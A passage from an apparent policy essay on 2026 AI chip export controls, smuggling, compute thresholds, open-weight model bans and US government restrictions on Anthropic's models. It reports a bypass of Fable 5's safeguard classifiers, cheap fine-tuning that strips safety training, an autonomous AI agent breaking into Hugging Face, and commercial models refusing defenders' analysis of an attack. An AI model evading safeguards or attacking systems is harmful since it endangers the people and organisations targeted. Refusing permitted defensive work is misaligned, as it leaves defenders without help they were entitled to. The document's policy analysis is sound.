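| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | BIS says Chinese subsidiaries abroad still need licences | Tighter in practice |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five transit countries | Tighter |

Trade bargaining explains much of the loosening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. After BIS extended its blacklist in September 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and both governments backed down. BIS suspended the blacklist extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

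The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. Trump said after the summit that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, arrange third-party testing of the chips in the United States, and guard against unauthorized remote use. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision to allow the sales followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

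Huang later told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. This is a serious strategic argument for exports, since a customer who can't buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei. But neither this argument nor a tariff shows that the H200 is less useful for designing weapons than BIS thought when it was refusing licences. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in sales it used to forbid.

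China then restricted access more tightly than the United States did, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and Nvidia had stopped shipping after sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter.

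### The rule of November 2026

Dropping the diffusion rule also created confusion about who needed a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 explaining that the 2023 requirement for such subsidiaries had never lapsed.

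In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. BIS calls the requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", and the critics expect extensions of this kind.

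Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule took effect on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS had not asked for comments beforehand.

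*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, with writing the rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* had already reported, citing three people, that the head of BIS was pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over how to regulate overseas sales.

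Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, days after resigning as Nvidia's chief executive over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. He had returned to the job by then, and told the committee he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, blamed both Huang and the administration for the sales (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump, by contrast, had phoned Huang twice while he was out of the job (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

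### How many chips leak

At the hearing Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nobody knows how many.

Criminal cases give the firmest evidence of smuggling but the lowest figures. Gomes reports that in December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

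The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

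Ordinary servers can legally take the same route, so that gap alone does not show smuggling. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach. They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of their total. The rest of the total depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and outsiders can't easily check. It is also impossible to tell from a high price whether a particular server had a licence. Even so, $11 billion is almost 70 times the value of the chips in the Justice Department's case, so prosecutors are probably catching very little of the trade.

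These figures don't include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The November rule covers large rentals in other countries, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Those chips are not exported, because they never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export law to remote use. Nanos and colleagues list it among the measures still to come.

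### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and to report signs of diversion.

One way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, so the true limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy, but a chip in Beijing can't answer a server in Singapore fast enough to appear to be in Malaysia.

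The location check would make smuggling riskier without reducing the number of lawful owners, and it might allow BIS to license sales more freely. But it works only on chips that have the feature, and it can't detect remote use. If someone in Shanghai uses a chip in Malaysia, the chip still correctly reports its location as Malaysia.

Some proposals go beyond tracking chips' location. Gomes supports hardware that would log training runs and cap the computing power available to work it can't verify. Whoever controlled those caps would have power over machines that other people had already bought, much as the operators of DNA screening systems will have power over new synthesizers.

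Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, which it says would create security flaws. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible tracking features and back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. A mandatory check could therefore drive away lawful Chinese buyers too. Nvidia has since introduced its own tool for detecting smuggling, Fleet Intelligence, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone.

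### Distillation

A developer can also get around the chip controls by distilling a stronger American model. The developer sends that model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It still needs chips, but it can skip much of the expensive work of discovering how to produce good answers. Export rules for hardware can't stop this, because the answers are text.

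On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

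Reuters also found disagreement about the importance of distillation. One American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures give some support to both views. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. DeepSeek may have used other companies' models or escaped detection, but 150,000 exchanges would probably explain little of its success.

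If distillation explains most of China's progress, the chip controls may be working better than they seem, since Chinese companies still depend on American models to keep up. If it explains little, stricter limits on American models would barely slow China and would inconvenience honest customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on training with their models' outputs. The two companies would want to stop rivals from copying their models even without chip controls, so the tighter limits are only partly a response to circumvention.

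### The four premises

The evidence is mixed on whether the controls are getting easier to circumvent. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, so a fixed limit on chips prevents less each year. The most advanced training still needs huge numbers of chips that few companies can make. But the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which may help weaken US control over the chip supply. James reports that Chinese chips already dominate the Chinese market.

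US officials tightened the rules quickly after leaks. In less than two and a half years, a rule about two chip specifications grew into a worldwide licensing system. Smuggling continued after May 2025, but the administration loosened the rules for most of the next 18 months. It changed course when the Megaspeed affair and pressure from Congress made leniency politically damaging. Evasion gave officials a reason to tighten the rules, but whether they did so depended on trade talks, lobbying and scandal.

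The effect on the number of holders varies by country. In China, Washington approved only ten buyers for the H200, which favours the largest companies. In the five transit countries, the exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local data centres that have broken no rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks there had paused loans for data centres. Control over sales has also become more centralized, since data centres in Malaysia and Brazil now need permission from Washington. But the diffusion rule, which would have centralized control much further, never came into force, and China's growing chip industry reduces Washington's control over the world's supply.

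The evidence gives the least support to the premise that the steps are hard to reverse. The government dropped the diffusion rule after four months, the H20 restriction after three and the blacklist extension after less than two. But the core restrictions of 2022 and 2023 have lasted, and Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls despite the "fits and starts". The November rule may also be dropped. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). BIS had issued the rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, with a deadline approaching for the two countries' minerals deal (Stan, *China weighs response to new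 US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

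## Limits on AI training and open weights

Export controls on chips limit who can own powerful computers. Governments could also limit how much computing is used to train any one model, whoever owns the machines, or stop developers from publishing a model's weights. These last two limits are connected because someone who can download a model's weights doesn't have to train it.

### Why laws count operations

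Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take 117 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Regulators like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that a high threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code. But compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is, so Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

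Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers don't need permission to start training, so this is closest to level 1 on the scale of control, with extra duties. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both the Act and the order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent way to check them.

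Some treaty proposals would turn the threshold into a limit that nobody may exceed. If the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe, it may fail by missing a single model, whereas a threshold used only as a filter is still useful if it misses a few.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of this progress: an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. Big spenders also get better models for their money, so they usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later, and they catch up with the leaders only where performance stops improving,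 as it did years ago in reading handwritten digits.

Training gets cheaper because chips cost less and algorithms need fewer operations. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a compute threshold, and better algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous model below it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The table shows how many operations a dangerous capability would take in three years if it takes 10^26 today.

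| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed, at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10,000 H100s for 117 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,000 H100s for 43 days |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 100 H100s for 12 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | One H100 for 5 days |

Real training runs are slower than this, but the rows differ so much that this hardly matters. Inspectors would still be looking for a sizeable data centre with 3-fold gains, but for a single chip with 60-fold gains. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether either would last three years.

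To keep covering models with this capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. But Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. As training gets cheaper, more small developers exceed the threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and supervision more expensive. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are fairly safe. Fixed thresholds do become less effective over time, but so far this has not led to stricter ones. The United States dropped its reporting rule, and Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold tenfold, to 10^26.

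### What a ceiling would need

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI if they decide it is too dangerous. Of the accounts by supporters of restraint, his paper most clearly describes what the critics call escalation.

Barnett starts from an international agreement that is already strict. States would ban training above a compute threshold, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. He then considers what could weaken the agreement and how governments might respond.

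| What goes wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms bring dangerous models under the threshold | Lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Limit the memory of unmonitored chips, have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, or use intelligence agencies |
| Researchers keep finding more efficient methods | Restrict more research, track researchers and interview them regularly |
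| Someone trains a dangerous model | Monitor the use of models as well as training, and watch the developer for leaks |
| The dangerous model's weights become public | Probably none that works |

A model's use is much harder to control than its training. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Ordering the developer to delete a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

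Howard predicted in 2023 that AI controls would end with governments monitoring personal computers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list limiting sales of personal computers and gaming chips as a possible measure. They hope to exempt consumers, but think this may be impossible if powerful models have already spread or dangerous training needs very little compute.

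### Would acting early avoid this?

Barnett, contrary to Howard, concludes that governments should start sooner. He wants them to track AI chips now, keep chipmaking in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. Barnett and colleagues argued in 2025 that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require "much more invasive measures", so some oversight now could mean less intrusion later. Pilz and colleagues give a reason to agree, which is that a pause works best while few developers can build the models it would cover, and the number of such developers grows every year.

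Barnett therefore accepts the critics' first two premises, that circumvention gets easier and that effective controls would have to tighten in response. Starting early would avoid tighter controls later only if it slowed the erosion of the first ones, and most of his immediate proposals would not. Tracking chips, for example, doesn't stop algorithms from improving, though restricting research might slow them. If it cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the capability in the example would still take 3 × 10^25 operations after three years, instead of 3.7 × 10^24. But officials would then decide what research people may do, a power that the NSA sought over cryptography in the 1970s and never got. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

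The monitoring technology may also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to enforce such rules would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. By then, even on the fastest schedule and with only 3-fold gains, the capability in the example would take about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or 100 H100s running for four weeks.

Some of the early measures would centralize AI by themselves. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Many people would still use AI, but a few companies would own the machines and could cut off customers. Like the nuclear plan of 1946, this would concentrate control before the leaks, as a precaution against them.

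The ceiling would work differently because it would also bind the largest companies and the governments themselves. Nobody could have a model above it, so nobody could monopolize such models. Power would lie with the states that set the threshold and ran the inspections. Barnett and colleagues call their measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". They are willing to accept that to avoid other dangers, including a small group using AI to seize control.

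Stricter rules do not always need more intrusive enforcement. Barnett and colleagues also consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival countries could check that a few dozen enormous factories had stopped making them, without monitoring how anyone used computers. Barnett and colleagues think the halt could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough, although it would be extremely expensive.

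Barnett's paper supports the escalation argument's account of what full control would require. It is much weaker evidence of what governments would do, since they could give up at any step in the table. Barnett thinks that if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably become unworkable. That collapse of control would have its own dangers, but it would not be a monopoly.

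### The dispute over open weights

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X, on 24 July, to oppose such a ban and share an open letter.

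Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signers accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because each is a single point of failure and outsiders can't examine it. They also say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

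By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had joined, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never asked for one. He argued that a ban on American businesses would do little against misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption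 that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly weaponize a virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

Both sides opposed a ban, but a test that applied to everyone could still favor closed models, depending on what it measured. Gomes cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. If the test measures whether safeguards survive that kind of tampering, a dangerous open model will fail, while an equally capable closed one may pass because its developer can keep users from altering it. Closed models that customers can retrain have the same weakness, and the experiment worked on one of those too. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer. Until they do, a strict test could end open releases at the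 frontier without a formal ban. He also concedes that testing would have to include China to be effective.

In August the Japanese outlet クラウド Watch (2026) reported in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* that the American government's safety review did not cover open-weight models. By mid-October Washington had neither banned Chinese models nor blacklisted their makers over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The newsletter describes narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases and support for American open models. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

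The next restriction may come from China. By July its commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by forbidding public release, according to a Reuters report described by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). In October Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Chinese companies publish the best open weights, so if they stopped, users elsewhere would depend more on a few closed American models. The published copies would remain, but they would fall further behind newer models each year.

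### Whether a ban could work, and whether it would be legal

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) examines whether and how a government could ban open weights. It could forbid businesses to use certain models and order American websites to remove them, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. To stop all use, a government would have to search private computers.

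There is reason to restrict open weights before publication or not at all. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The abandoned AI diffusion rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights. It also included a loosening planned in advance, which is rare. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so its limit would have loosened as open models improved.

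Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the American constitution's protection of free speech. In the 1999 *Bernstein* case, an appeals court treated encryption source code as speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are harder to treat as speech because they are billions of computer-generated numbers that nobody can read like a program. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them. Even if weights are speech, a court might allow some limits. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

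In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A licence that met the *Bernstein* judges' objections would need clear standards, short deadlines and prompt appeals. It would be closer to level 2 than level 3, and much harder to use to favour a few companies.

### Whom does withholding delay?

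The usual argument for keeping weights private is that it delays attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who is actually delayed. Withholding a model could delay a small hospital trying to protect its network more than it delays an attacker, because a state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign one, and the hospital usually can't.

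In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group with rate *λ* has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). After one year, the chance is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Publishing the weights immediately would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

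Commey also adds up each group's access over time, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *ρ*, the total is *λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)). At his rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. The total increases with *λ*, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

This does not show that publishing is better, because Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals who would never steal a model but would download a free one. Release gives them almost the whole capability at once and cannot be reversed. With his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards about 1.7 years later, though releasing it immediately with safeguards is nearly as good. An early start only helps if defenders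 use it in time. If they need about five months on average to put protection in place, a three-month lead gives them a 42% chance of finishing before both the adversaries and the public release, while a 1.7-year lead gives them a 72% chance.

Commey calls the rates illustrative, and the results depend heavily on such choices. Keeping the model private was best in 8% of the combinations he tried when he varied the inputs only a little, and in 32% when he varied them a lot. He also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but one Chinese release can give both a capability on the same day. He treats access as all or nothing, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which few hospitals have. Finally, he assumes that the developer chooses a policy once and keeps to it, so nobody can tighten the rules in response to leaks.

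Even so, Commey's model shows what a controller who weighed costs and benefits would prefer. In its main set of combinations, keeping an AI model private was best in 25% of cases when adversaries found substitutes slowly and in 13% when they found them quickly. Easier circumvention therefore made restriction less attractive, contrary to the critics' second premise. As opportunistic misuse grew, the share of cases in which restriction was best rose from 3% to 38%. So a controller who worries mainly about amateurs has a reason to keep restrictions even when professionals can evade them.

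An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey warns that this single case can't show how often such refusals happen. A closed-model company could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders special access.

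### Where the risk goes

Gomes thinks restricting open weights would move much of the risk to places where it is harder to see. People would use models through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people ignore workplace bans on convenient tools, but it provides little evidence about whether a ban on open weights would stop someone from building a weapon.

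His argument is stronger for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Most of the rest cannot train a large model, so their realistic options are to adapt an open one or send their data abroad. Gomes expects fewer of them to evade a restriction that comes with a legal alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud service. That might keep more of their activity visible, but they would still depend on whoever ran the service.

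Gomes would rather leave weights open and put the controls in the chips, under an international body similar to the IAEA. But one rule he proposes would allow the most capable models to run only as approved copies on approved hardware. Anyone could download such a model but would need permission to run it, which is not what most people mean by open. He also expects the body to add rules over time. The approval system would cover fewer machines than a ban on weights would have to, since it would not reach old chips or small models, and he accepts those gaps. To spread power, he wants regional organizations such as the African Union to check compliance, and suggests that a group of states could set the rules together.

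## The US government and the release of AI models in 2026

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide who can use the model. In early 2026 American AI companies made that decision themselves. By August the government had forced one of them to withdraw two models, asked another to hold back a model, and written rules, which few people have read, for reviewing future models.

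### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

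On the scale of control, this was a discretionary licence (level 3), but granted by a company instead of the government. The government soon gained an informal say. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company denied that it lacked computing power and said it was discussing new partners with the government. On 2 June, after those talks, it announced about 150 more partners. The number of organizations with access had roughly quadrupled in two months, although each still needed Anthropic's approval.

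President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the same day. It gave officials 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release AI models.

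Formally, developers therefore stayed at level 0. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order at face value, as the work of an administration that wanted little regulation. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned that secret benchmarks could still turn officials into gatekeepers and favour established companies. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argued that the order provided the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system, since a regulator would first need a way to measure when a model is dangerous.

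A developer could decline the review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a possible gap. But the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that declined could find it harder to win government contracts.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

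Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to end access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

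An unnamed official defended the order to Politico as "a last resort" and said the White House had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It tested several weaker models already available, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

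Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail, so companies could hardly release any new models if one narrow failure justified a recall. The government appeared to have almost no tolerance for leaks, and Howard's argument about escalation is strongest in that case.

But the government did not keep to that standard. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

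Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so it restricts legitimate users too. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious failures, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

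Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score such failures. A failure would score higher if it gave users much more capability than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to exploit and was easy to discover. If the government accepted a scale like this, both sides would know in advance which failures called for a patch and which for an emergency order. The scale would give them an agreed leak tolerance, but its drawback is that the largest companies are writing it.

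### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for this letter uncertain. One of the rules the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

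It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not its weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

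Customers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, and the department could cite this in reply. But its rules on foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The abandoned AI diffusion rule would have created a control category for model weights. Without that category, officials who wanted to restrict a model had to improvise.

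The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI strategy, expects the courts to settle such disputes. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he prefers rules for AI companies to rules for their models, partly because courts may treat a language model's output as speech. The government might keep its control even if it lost in court. After judges ruled in the 1920s that Herbert Hoover had no discretion over radio licences, Congress created a commission with that discretion.

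### GPT-5.6

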